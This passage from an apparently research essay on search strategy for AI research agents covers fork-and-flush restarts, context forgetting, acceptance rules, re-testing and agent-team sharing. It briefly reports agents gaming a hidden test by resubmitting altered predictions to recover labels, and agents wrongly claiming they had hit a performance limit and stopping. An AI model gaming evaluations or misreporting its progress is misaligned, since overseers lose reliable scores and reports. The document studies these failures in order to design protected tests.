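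An idea basin is defined more loosely than a basin in the NK model, and the clustering method would divide any set of points into clusters, even if there were no basins. On a scheduling problem, the clusters overlapped and runs moved freely between them. The evidence for basins is stronger on AHC014, a programming-contest problem, where the two best of eight runs shared one cluster and the other six stayed in a different one.

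Fork-and-flush is meant to move an agent out of its basin without throwing away its work. Four agents start from scratch, each with about 6% of the total budget, and the one with the best score becomes the leader. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget. Four new agents then each receive a copy of its files but none of its conversation, work separately for another 6% each, and the best becomes the new leader. This repeats at 66%. The twelve short branches use about 72% of the budget, including about 54% on branches that are later discarded.

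The researchers compared this with one uninterrupted run and with the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget. They rescaled each problem's scores so the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. On 11 of the 13 problems, they also tried clearing the conversation without adding branches, and adding branches that kept the conversation.

| Method | 13 problems | 11 problems |
|---|---|---|
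| One uninterrupted run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four quarter-budget runs | 0.54 | not reported |
| Clear the conversation only | not run | 0.55 |
| Add branches only | not run | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 problems, but the rescaling makes some small differences look large. On one problem the average rose only from 72.59 to 72.81, while on another it rose from 24.6 to 49.5.

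Each part helped on average, but clearing the conversation alone was unreliable. It did worse than an uninterrupted run on five of the 11 problems, whereas adding branches alone did worse on only one. This is probably because a single fresh agent may make a poor choice, while with four agents the method can keep the best one.

A code-breaking problem with 200 cases of varying difficulty was the exception to the overall result. A single run solved 155.3 cases on average, compared with 144.6 for fork-and-flush and 141.1 for the best of four. Clearing the conversation and adding branches also each lowered the result on their own. Since the score counts cases solved, progress may depend more on accumulated experience than on finding one better design, but that explanation is a guess.

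A fresh conversation can help an agent leave its basin, but many agents stay there. In one run on a shape-packing problem, three of the four fresh branches stayed almost exactly where they were. The fourth moved 43 times as far as a typical step, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs. Telling agents to choose a fundamentally different approach didn't help. Two of the four branches in each later round were given this instruction, and the winner was one of those two 46% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

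The researchers first set new branches to start only when progress stopped. In 15 of 25 runs, the budget ran out before this trigger fired, partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the timer. Levinthal and March described a similar problem in firms, where improving an existing technology reduces the pressure to look for a better one. Restarting at preset points avoids this problem.

### Discarding the files too

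*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, at each restart, discards the conversation and every file except the best solution and its score. A fresh agent then continues from that solution, with no record of what the previous agent tried.

Their clearest experiment starts from runs that had plateaued on AHC014. From the same point, some agents continued as before and others started fresh, and each made 30 more proposals. In the team condition, agents could also read one another's solutions. Each figure is an average over three repetitions.

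| Set-up | Gain if continued | Cost | Gain after forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Forgetting cost less because the model no longer had to process a long conversation at every turn. The gains varied widely between repetitions, especially for the team (standard deviation 6.9 points). But forgetting did better on average in all three set-ups, and its advantage would probably have been larger with equal spending.

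The problem was that the agents' edits had shrunk. Agents changed about 100 lines at a time at the start of a run, but later a single agent changed only a few. Over the first ten proposals after the plateau, the median edit was 6 lines for agents that continued and 40 for those that started fresh. The fresh agents also did about three times as much reasoning per proposal. Their edits shrank again as the new conversation grew, so one restart fixed the problem only temporarily.

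Some agents stopped searching. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, single agents produced no new solution in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns used about two thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote that it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 processor cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and the team with forgetting reached 1,077. An agent's claim that no further improvement is possible is therefore weak evidence for ending a run.

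Tan and colleagues also tested forgetting in full runs, where a team that forgot three times did best on all four tasks. That comparison is less clear, because the teams could read one another's solutions and the agents in the other conditions could not. Of the 36 restarts, 32 led to a new best solution in the next round, although the gains shrank, from 11.2% to 4.8% to 1.7% on AHC014.

Levinthal and March noted in 1993 that organisations that forget past lessons run more experiments, most of them unrewarding, though an occasional one opens a new direction. They thought forgetting did sustain exploration, but wastefully. Less is wasted when a test takes minutes and the best solution is kept.

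Nobody has compared keeping the files with discarding them in otherwise identical runs. The two studies used some of the same tasks but different models, budgets and scoring scales. Keeping the files saves useful tools and prevents a fresh agent from repeating known failures, but it also preserves the early judgments that produce the hot stove effect. Discarding the files gives wrongly rejected ideas another chance, but the agent may waste time on ideas that were rightly rejected.

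### The arithmetic of restarting

Suppose that one run in five lands in a good basin, and that runs are independent. The chance that n runs include at least one good one is

$$1-(1-0.2)^n$$

This gives 0.20 for one run, 0.36 for two, 0.59 for four and 0.83 for eight. But if the budget is fixed, each of four runs gets only a quarter of it.

Whether to split the budget across four runs depends on how much a run achieves with a quarter of the budget. Suppose a full-length run scores 1.0 in a good basin and 0.6 in a poor one. A single full-length run then averages 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If a quarter-length run reaches a fraction q of those scores, the best of four averages (0.59 × 1.0 + 0.41 × 0.6)q, or about 0.84q. Splitting the budget therefore gives a higher average score only if q is above about 0.81.

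The AHC014 results in *Fork-and-Flush* suggest that splitting one long run into several shorter ones can lose more from the reduced time per run than it gains from the extra chances. Two of eight full-length runs ended in the better cluster, and at that rate four runs would include at least one such run 68% of the time. Yet the best of four quarter-length runs averaged 20.7, slightly below the 23.7 for one full-length run, while fork-and-flush averaged 57.5.

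Starting four short branches and continuing only the best is a compromise. If each branch gets 6% of the budget and there are no later rounds, the chosen branch gets 82% in total, including its first 6%. The benefit depends on how well early scores identify the right branch. The chance of continuing in a good basin is back to 0.20 if the scores carry no information, because the choice is then random, and 0.59 if they always identify a good basin when there is one. Real problems will fall somewhere in between, and early scores will underrate directions that are slow to develop.

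Assuming that runs are independent also overstates the chance of success when the same model drives every run. Suppose the model finds a good basin in 40% of runs on half of all problems and never on the other half. The average is still one run in five, but four runs will include a good one only 44% of the time.

Restarting can't help if every run comes out the same. *Fork-and-Flush* examined how much runs differed on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. They differed most when a model performed about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver, and hardly differed when the puzzles were trivial or hopelessly hard.

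### Do the findings conflict?

Station's results seem to favour commitment, while the other two studies favour fresh starts. The distinction between noisy and clear results that *Cautious Exploitation* draws may explain this. Station's agents had no score, so they could learn little from a failed experiment about whether their direction was worthwhile. In those conditions, the simulation favours changing one's mind slowly. The problems in *Fork-and-Flush* had exact, repeatable scores, so an agent could tell at once how good a solution was, and the main danger was settling for it too soon.

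A restart can also keep the same direction, so the policies conflict less than they seem to. Fork-and-flush and forgetting both keep the best solution and discard the reasoning that led to it. Most of the fresh branches in the shape-packing run continued with the same approach. Station held its research agents to a direction but also replaced them. No agent could stay for more than 150 of the 300 ticks, and a successor could inherit the notes but not the conversation.

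Fresh agents also need to persist. In one team run on the simulated processor, the best program took 1,201 cycles before the agents forgot. A fresh agent then tried a much larger change. Its first version took 1,409 cycles, and its second matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a small trick from another agent's code and reached 1,136, the largest single improvement of that round. A rule that ended a direction after one bad result would have missed this improvement. Fork-and-flush similarly gives each branch its full 6% of the budget before judging it, which amounts to a short commitment period.

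All three studies are therefore consistent with staying in a direction long enough to develop it, without doing all the work in one ever-longer conversation. None of them tested that policy directly. The explanation based on scores is also untested, since the studies used different models and nobody has tried Station's commitment rule on AHC014 or fork-and-flush on Station's questions. If the explanation is right, the commitment rule should help less on AHC014, and fork-and-flush should help less on Station's questions because someone would have to choose the winning branch by judgment.

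### Choosing for a particular run

When tests use few resources and the score is reliable, the evidence favours starting with several short branches, then bringing in fresh agents at fixed points. Each branch has to be long enough to have a good chance of finding an improvement. At the success rate of Karpathy's longer run, a branch of 18 experiments, or 6% of a 300-experiment budget, would find no improvement 59% of the time. A branch would need about 80 experiments for a 90% chance of finding one. Four branches of that length would exceed the whole budget, so the overseer would do better with one round of two branches.

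When no score can show whether the agent should persist, she should agree on a commitment period with it before work starts, along with the few discoveries that would end the period early. Station's period was 60 ticks, a fifth of the run, and that fraction is a reasonable first guess. She should scrutinize the agent's proposal more closely than Station's supervisor did, because that supervisor was instructed to approve most first proposals and then enforce them. Partway through, an outside reviewer, either a person or another model, can check that the agent is still answering the original question. A person's time is probably most useful when the agent proposes to change direction.

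Many problems fall between these cases. For example, a training script has a score, but a good idea may not improve it until several settings change. The overseer can keep each new direction for a set number of attempts even if the score doesn't improve, require at least two different implementations, and bring in a fresh agent if the edits become very small.

The fresh agent should always receive the best solution. Whether it should also receive the record of failures depends on how long a failed attempt would take to repeat. Repeating a five-minute test wastes little time, but repeating a six-day training run, like the longest in Safdar and Saadeldin's study, could use up much of the remaining budget. One untested compromise is to pass on each earlier attempt with its settings and score, but leave out the previous agent's conclusions about which approaches are exhausted. The fresh agent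 can then avoid an exact repeat and still try a better version of the same idea.

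## Setting the rule for accepting a result

A search moves only when the agent accepts a result, so persisting, jumping and restarting all depend on how the agent judges what it finds. An agent with excellent ideas makes no progress if its acceptance rule rejects them. On a rugged landscape, however, the most accurate judgments do not always produce the best search.

In the three-choice training script, 010 scores 0.55, and changing any one choice lowers the score. An agent that judges every result correctly rejects all three changes and stays at 010. An agent that wrongly accepts the longer warm-up drops to 0.48 at 011, but one more change can then take it to 0.83 at 111. Wrongly rejecting a change can also help. If an agent at 000 misreads the larger batch as a failure, it will adopt the warm-up instead, and every uphill path from there leads to 0.83.

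### When mistakes help

Knudsen and Levinthal (2007), in *Two Faces of Search*, argued that formal models of learning had covered how searchers discover their options but largely ignored the mistakes people make in judging them. They gave simulated decision-makers on NK landscapes imperfect judgment and placed them in different organisational structures. Levinthal's *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2021) cites this work for the idea that an organisation can preserve variety by applying a single criterion noisily.

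Noisy judgment can help because small mistakes are more likely than large ones. Jafari Songhori (2013), in *Implications of patterned interactions in complex systems*, describes a fallible decision-maker with a linear rule, f(x) = αx + β. Suppose x is the change in score and f(x) is the chance of accepting it, with β = 0.5 and α = 2. An agent at the low peak, 010, would then accept a randomly chosen single change, and so leave the peak, 24% of the time, while an agent at the high peak, 111, would do so only 2% of the time.

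This pattern is typical in the NK model because a solution's neighbours keep only part of its advantage over the average. The better a solution is, the further its neighbours usually fall below it, so an agent has to make a bigger mistake to leave it.

*Evaluating the New* (Baumann and Martignoni, 2011) simulated firms whose judgment erred consistently in one direction. Each firm had eight interacting choices (K = 5) and considered one random change to a single choice per period. The biased firms added a fixed bonus to the apparent value of anything new, or subtracted one, and learned the true value only after adopting the change. After five periods the unbiased firms were ahead. After 500, firms with a small bonus had overtaken them, because accepting slightly worse options had taken them off low peaks. When the bonus exceeded about 0.1, which is about one standard deviation of the value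 of a random solution on these landscapes, performance fell steeply because the firms kept abandoning good solutions for worse ones.

The training script shows the same limits. An agent with a bonus below 0.07 stays at 010. With any bonus between 0.07 and 0.22, it eventually reaches 111 from every starting point and stays there. Above 0.22, it also starts to leave 111. At 0.10, an agent that picks its changes at random needs 9.6 trials on average to get from 010 to 111.

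Baumann and Martignoni found that unbiased judgment was best on smooth landscapes, which have no low peaks to escape, and on landscapes that changed every ten periods, because the firms never had time to recover what they had given up. The best bonus was smaller when a firm could change more choices at once.

When the firms' judgments varied at random from one period to the next, the best-tuned firms ended at 94 to 96% of the height of the highest peak, whatever the size of the errors. But when the errors were large, the best bonus could be negative. A research loop with a noisy score already accepts some worse solutions by accident, so an overseer should measure the noise before deliberately adding any tolerance for them.

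Tolerance is safer for an agent than for a firm. Baumann and Martignoni scored each firm by its position at the time, whereas an agent can save its best script and explore from a copy. Exploring then uses up experiments, but the agent can't lose its best script.

A less demanding rule can help even when the agent makes no errors. In *Better than Best*, simulated communities searched NK landscapes. Communities whose members adopted any better solution kept a variety of approaches for longer than communities whose members adopted only the best one.

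### Adding a second judge

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analysed how an organisation's structure affects its members' errors. It contrasted a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one judge can approve it.

Suppose each of two judges passes 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and the judges err independently. Requiring both to approve lets through fewer bad proposals than a single judge would (0.3² = 9%), but also fewer good ones (0.8² = 64%). Requiring only one approval lets through more good proposals (1 − 0.2² = 96%), but also more bad ones (1 − 0.7² = 51%).

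In a research loop, bad proposals greatly outnumber good ones. The table shows the results of applying these rates to 700 changes, 20 of them good, which is the proportion in Karpathy's longer run.

| Who must approve | Good changes kept, of 20 | Bad changes kept, of 680 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16 | 204 |
| Both of two judges | 13 | 61 |
| Either of two judges | 19 | 347 |
| At least two of three judges | 18 | 147 |

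Giving a person a veto over the agent's acceptances creates a hierarchy. She reads the 220 changes that the agent accepted, removes 143 bad ones and loses three good ones. If she can rescue rejected changes instead, she reads the other 480, recovers three good ones and lets in 143 bad ones. Replacing the veto with a rescue is worthwhile here only if losing a good change is more than about 45 times as harmful as keeping a bad one. If half of all proposals were good, that threshold would be only 1.3 times.

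This favours a veto for most loops, with the overseer rescuing a result only when she has a particular reason to doubt the agent's verdict. For example, she might rescue a new optimizer because she knows the agent tested it without a warm-up.

A majority of three judges makes fewer errors of both kinds than one judge, but it requires more verdicts. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the errors that committees avoid against the time their members spend.

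These gains shrink when judges share their mistakes. Suppose one of two judges copies the other's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise. Requiring both to approve then passes 72% of good proposals and about 20% of bad ones. A second copy of the agent's language model, or a person who looks only at the agent's score, probably shares many of the agent's errors.

If two judges each give a yes or no and both must approve, their order doesn't affect which proposals pass. Their order can matter when they choose the best of several options. *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures* (2005) finds that two judges who can't communicate choose better when the more accurate one screens first. A person can seldom screen hundreds of candidates first, so the agent should pass on its readings along with its shortlist.

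### Why the winner looks too good

An agent that picks the candidate with the highest score tends to overestimate it, even when the scoring is unbiased. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and the agent tests each one once, with normally distributed errors. The top scorer will appear, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. Testing each candidate four times and averaging the results halves this error to about 0.9, but takes 80 tests instead of 20.

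Re-testing only the winning candidate takes fewer tests. The agent did not use the new readings to choose it, so they are not biased upwards. She should judge the result on those readings alone, because averaging in the original one brings back some of the bias.

When candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true values have a standard deviation of τ and a single reading has an error of σ, a candidate with n readings has

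$$\text{expected true lead}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\times\text{observed lead},$$

where the lead is over the average candidate and both true values and errors follow normal distributions. If τ and σ are equal, half of the lead after one reading is luck. After four readings it is a fifth.

A loop that keeps every improvement accumulates this luck. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that have no effect. It will still accept about four of them, by the record calculation used earlier for blind jumps, and its recorded best score will end up about 2.5 standard deviations too good. If the next edit brings a real gain of one standard deviation, it will have less than a one in ten chance of beating that record.

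If the agent instead reruns the current best version alongside each new one, an edit with the same gain passes 76% of the time. Half of all useless edits also pass, so this rule is better for choosing what to try next than for deciding what works.

### How agents divide their tests

Every repeat uses up a test that could have gone to a new candidate. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured how five language models handle this choice in a simulated laboratory. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates, and the true value of each is known.

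One landscape was an NK landscape with K = 1. The other two came from measurements of real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the names of the amino acids scrambled so that a model could not answer from memory. An agent had 60 tests, in 15 rounds of four, and then nominated one candidate. Only the top 7% of candidates worked. The simulation rejected orders to test the rest and requested a replacement, up to three times. About 15% of valid tests failed at random, and the others returned the true value with an error of about 7.3%.

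Karim and Keon compared the models with simple scripted rules. A "guessing rule" re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and spends the remaining tests on untried neighbours. A "model-guided rule" estimates how much each letter adds at each position, orders the candidates that look best by those estimates, and re-tests its leaders.

They divided each agent's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate on the landscape and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. On the NK landscape, where the best candidate is worth 8.76 and every run started from one worth 6.87, the results were:

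| Searcher | Tests spent on repeats | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

The model-guided rule spent 38% of its tests on repeats and reached 7.93. Every language model did worse than both rules. The models that repeated the most tests tried few candidates but chose almost perfectly among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78% of its runs it nominated a candidate it had measured only once.

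The final picks on this landscape differ little, so the proteins show the harm of over-testing more clearly. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. Their picks were worth 1.12 and 0.84, against 6.09 for the guessing rule.

Noise explains only part of the repetition. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact on the NK landscape, the three heaviest re-testers still spent roughly half to nearly all of their tests on repeats. To find the cause, they gave these models three aids:

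- A ledger listed the average reading and standard error for each candidate. It changed the share of repeats by less than five percentage points.
- A note explained how the landscape was built. It also changed the share by less than five points.
- A menu offered ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple statistical model. It cut the share by 18 to 31 points.

On GB1, the menu raised the picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. Those models had apparently been repeating tests because they lacked new candidates worth trying. The menu also did some of the searching, so the result is better evidence about pairing a language model with a statistical model than about improving the language model's own judgment.

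Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a different remedy. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the NK landscape and replaced the last round with re-tests of its three leading candidates. This recovered only about 23% of its selection loss, because by then Gemini had dozens of candidates that had been measured only once, and four tests could check only a few of them. Karim and Keon suggest re-testing a leader in every round, as the model-guided rule does.

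With reasoning raised to medium, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated fewer tests on the NK landscape, but their final picks got worse.

The right share of repeats depends on the problem. At the normal level of noise, the guessing rule did best with one re-test per round on the NK landscape and none on the proteins. The ten best candidates on the NK landscape span only 0.32 standard deviations of measurement error, so measuring each one once can easily put them in the wrong order. The top ten span 2.95 standard deviations on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ. An overseer therefore needs to know how far apart her leading candidates are, as well as how noisy the score is.

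These agents had no tools, and they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting except in the separate reasoning trial. A research agent with a database of past results may divide its tests better. The simulation also treated testing a new candidate as no more work than repeating a test, while a real laboratory has to make the new candidate first, which would favour more repeats. The method carries over most easily. An overseer can use an agent's log to calculate the share of repeats and count the readings behind the agent's current best candidate.

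### Richer feedback and a protected test

Repeating a trial makes its score more reliable but doesn't show what to try next. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents need more information from each trial and a separate test for deciding what counts as a discovery.

The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on many altered inputs. Very few inputs expose a bug, so modern fuzzers also record coverage, meaning which parts of the software each input reached, and base later inputs on those that reached new parts. Coverage guides the search, but it takes a crash or another independent check to establish that there is a bug.

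Most research loops use one score for both jobs. He and colleagues would add a signal of progress in understanding, such as whether a trial ruled out an explanation or located a boundary. This signal has to be easy to obtain, lead towards real discoveries, and remain useful when an agent tries to maximise it.

When an agent at 010 tries the new optimizer, the final score falls to 0.36 and the agent discards the change. If the training script recorded its loss every few seconds, the record might show the loss shooting up at the start and then falling faster than before, which would suggest a longer warm-up. The agent could then propose the new optimizer and the longer warm-up together, and reach 111 without accepting a worse solution on the way.

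This kind of feedback clearly helps in software testing. Angora, a fuzzer cited by He and colleagues, estimates how changes to an input affect the conditions for reaching a new part of a program. On one program it met 97.0% of those conditions, compared with 77.4% for random changes. Research has no established equivalent of coverage, though. Even in software testing, the fuzzer with the most coverage did not necessarily find the most bugs in a comparison across many programs.

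Their only evidence from research is one worked example in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents run experiments to find the laws of simulated worlds. They first replayed 31 earlier runs and found two kinds of failure. One agent submitted a law whose predictions missed the agent's own data by 3.7 times the noise. Another ran experiments only under conditions where the wrong law and the right one give the same results.

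He and colleagues then showed an agent, after each experiment, how badly its current law fitted the data and what range of conditions it had explored. The agent had to acknowledge both readings before acting. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent with these readings recognised that its poor fit called for a different kind of law instead of more data of the same kind. It identified all three kinds of particle and scored 1.0 for its explanation. The same agent without the readings scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75.

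This compares one run with another, so chance could explain some of the difference, and He and colleagues present it only as proof that the approach can work. They also report that when the same readings were at the top of the prompt, the agent didn't mention them for an entire run. This fits the failure of Karim and Keon's ledger. Information seems to help an agent when it bears directly on the next action, and an overseer should check the log to see whether the agent uses it.

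The case for a protected final test is stronger. He and colleagues cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, in which agents chose their final solution by its score on validation data. Choosing the solution that did best on the hidden test would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had better solutions than the ones they submitted, but could not identify them from the validation score they were optimising.

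Letting the agent consult the hidden test wouldn't fix this, because the agent would start to optimise for that test too. Instead, He and colleagues recommend returning only a general verdict to the search, never a score. An agent that can ask often enough can still learn something from the verdicts, as Wen and colleagues found when their agents recovered hidden labels by resubmitting altered predictions.

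One objection is that the proposal is just Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the experiment expected to teach the most. He et al. reply that this method requires an explicit model with probabilities for the competing explanations, which open-ended research often lacks. They acknowledge that their proposal applies only once somebody has defined the problem, and does not explain how an agent would come to redefine it.

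The proposal is to test each part of the argument with controlled comparisons. The safest prediction is that protected tests reduce false discoveries, since this follows largely from the fact that the best of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. It is much less certain that any easily measured signal reliably predicts scientific progress.

### A loose rule for branches, a strict rule for claims

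An agent can explore from a worse solution without anyone claiming that it is better, so the overseer can use two acceptance rules in the same run, one for choosing which solution to explore from and one for claiming an improvement. This is an inference from the simulations and calculations above, and nobody has tested the combination on research agents.

Under the loose rule, an agent working in a branch, a separate copy of the work, may continue from a result that is slightly worse than the current one, provided that it has saved the best solution. The overseer sets a tolerance for how much worse the result can be. She should keep it well below the standard deviation of the varied scripts' scores in the neighbour test described earlier. She should reduce it further if the score is noisy, the remaining budget is short, or the agent already makes large changes. She can set it to zero if the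 problem looks smooth.

Each branch also needs a limit on its attempts. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* points out that most early innovations partly succeed and partly fail, and that a failed version can't prove that a later one won't work, so without a limit the agent could always justify another try. The book acknowledges that strict boundaries can also cut off unexpected discoveries, so the overseer might extend a branch when it produces something she did not expect.

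It may help to judge some branches by different criteria. The same book argues that varied ideas are of little use to an organisation that screens them all the same way. One branch of the training script could aim for low loss after five minutes, and another for the fastest fall in loss at the end of the run. The second criterion might favour designs that need longer to train.

The strict rule applies when the agent claims an improvement, or when a step is hard to undo, such as deleting data, spending much of the remaining budget or releasing a model to users. The overseer should fix the number of test runs and the required margin before seeing the results. Suppose she runs the old and new scripts 16 times each and accepts the new one only if its average score is better by at least 0.58 standard deviations of the noise in a single run. A useless change then passes 5% of the time, and a real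 gain of one standard deviation passes 88% of the time. At five minutes per run, the 32 runs take two hours and forty minutes.

She also has to allow for the number of claims. If ten branches all end in useless changes, the chance that at least one passes this test is 40%. Raising the required gain to 0.91 standard deviations cuts that chance to about 5%, but a real gain of one standard deviation then passes only 60% of the time. With more runs, she would miss fewer real gains. If each run takes days and she has time for only one or two, she should treat the result as a promising lead, however large the gain looks.

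The test should cover the complete solution under the conditions that matter. In simulations by Levinthal and Posen, firms that first perfected one part of their business improved quickly and survived early screening more often. But among the survivors, firms that had developed all the parts together performed better on average. Likewise, if the goal is a much larger model, a script that wins after five minutes has only passed an early screen.

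For the most consequential steps, the overseer can require that a result pass on a protected measure and that a person approve it after examining something other than the score, such as the code or the raw outputs. If the result fails either check, the agent can still continue from that branch under the loose rule, as long as nobody reports it as an improvement.

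## Dividing the search among several agents

An overseer running several agents has to decide how much of one another's work they should see. Separate agents can explore different basins, and when one finds a good solution, the others can build on it. But agents that copy too readily all end up in the same basin, where a team explores little more than a single agent would.

The three-choice training script shows both effects. Suppose two agents start from 000. One adopts the larger batch and moves to 010, which scores 0.55. The other adopts the longer warm-up and moves to 001, which scores 0.50. If they compare scores now, the second agent copies the first, and both are stuck on the low peak. If they instead work separately until neither can improve, the second agent reaches 111, which scores 0.83, and the first can then copy it.

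### Members and the code

March simulated this trade-off in the 1991 paper on exploration and exploitation. In the model, reality is a list of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. An organization has 50 members, who each hold a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has a "code" of procedures and accepted truths, which contains a belief about every fact, initially 0.

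Learning then runs in both directions. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁ in each period. The code learns only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of them disagree than agree with the code on some fact, the code changes its belief with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

With p₂ = 0.5 and a margin of three members, that is 87.5%. Nobody in the model tests a belief against reality, so all the knowledge comes from beliefs members held at the start or brought when they joined. Without newcomers, everyone eventually agrees, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops.

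A member who learns quickly from the code soon becomes more accurate, but the code can then learn nothing more from that member. If the code's opinion stays the same, a dissenting member has a 1% chance of still dissenting after two periods when p₁ is 0.9, and an 81% chance when p₁ is 0.1. Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it.

A group that mixed fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones got most of the benefit along the way, so individual members had no incentive to learn slowly. This is less of a problem with agents, because an overseer can assign some of them to learn slowly.

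Replacing members can have a similar effect. When members learned quickly, a moderate rate of replacement improved the code. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained what those people knew. When members learned slowly, replacement did harm because people left before the organization had used what it knew. Replacement mattered most when reality kept changing, because without it the code's knowledge eventually fell back to chance.

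In an agent team, the shared log or best script corresponds to the code in March's model, and an agent with an empty context corresponds to the newcomer. The forgetting experiments fit this reading, since teams gained more after a fresh start than by continuing. Unlike the members in March's model, agents run experiments, so they can still learn something new after they all agree. But copies of one language model start with nearly the same beliefs, whereas March's members started with random ones.

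### The dispute over networks

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied how sharing solutions affects a group's search on NK landscapes. Each simulated searcher looked at its neighbours in a network and copied the best solution among them if it beat its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution. The group improved faster at first when everyone could see everyone else, but did better in the long run when each searcher saw only a few others, because good solutions spread slowly enough for other approaches to develop.

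Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, found the reverse with people. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 searched a hidden two-dimensional map for its highest point. Over 15 rounds, each person saw where three others had searched and what they had earned. Mason and Watts arranged these links into eight networks, in which the average distance between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups with shorter distances earned more, even on complex maps. Mason and Watts suggested that people copied only partly and imprecisely, so the group kept enough variety even when information spread quickly.

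Both results can be right. In *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both in simulation by changing how searchers learned from one another. Slow networks did better when searchers copied the best performer they could see. When searchers instead followed the most common solution, fast networks did better, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* explains. Under this second rule, a new solution needs several supporters before anyone copies it, which probably protects variety as a slow network does under the first.

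Research agents that adopt the top entry on a leaderboard are copying the best performer, so the first case applies to them. *Impact of Network Structure on Collective Learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) supports this with an experiment on people. Participants in data science competitions built statistical models and adopted only solutions that scored better, much as autoresearch does. Slow networks beat fast ones in every trial, on both the best solution and the average.

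The results also depend on how researchers measure success. Mason and Watts counted what people earned throughout the search, so weak early rounds lowered the total for a group that delayed sharing. An overseer usually cares about the best solution at the end and can tolerate a slow start if the budget allows.

### Partial and occasional contact

In 2010 Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling extended March's model by letting members learn directly from one another within semi-isolated subgroups. A moderate number of links between the subgroups gave the best final performance, because good ideas could spread between subgroups without making everyone alike. This resembles Sewall Wright's partly isolated populations.

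Contact can also vary over time. *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) compared people who never saw one another's solutions, people who always did, and people who saw them at intervals. Compared with working alone, constant contact improved the average solution but made the best one worse. Intermittent contact kept the higher average without making the best solution worse.

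A simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) suggests that the timing helps because spreading solutions quickly is useful once a group has found good ones. The simulated groups did well when members first collaborated on new solutions and copied one another only later. After even one round of collaboration, the fully connected group did better than a group linked in a line, on both its best and its average result.

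The kind of information people share may matter as much as when they share it. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) varied the links among 16 people solving a complex problem. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. For agents, this would favour sharing measurements and bug reports immediately but holding back designs and explanations for a time. This is an inference, because the experiment did not separate the sharing of facts from the sharing of theories.

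Several searchers can also each take a part of the problem. In 2003, Nicolaj Siggelkow and Levinthal simulated firms that did this. Each division controlled some of the firm's choices and judged changes by its own performance. When choices in different divisions interacted heavily, the firms that did best in the long run divided the search at first and later reunited it.

The training script shows how a temporary division could help. Suppose the optimizer, batch and warm-up contribute 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40 at 010, and 0.44, 0.40 and 0.60 at 011. These average to the overall scores used throughout, 0.55 and 0.48. An agent responsible only for the warm-up would adopt the longer one because its part improves by 0.20, even though the overall score falls. If the agents then go back to judging changes by the overall score, the best next step is the new optimizer, which takes them to 111. Agents that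 stayed divided might keep undoing each other's gains. Most research loops lack a separate score for each part, so the overseer would have to find one, such as training stability for the warm-up.

### Sixteen copies of one model

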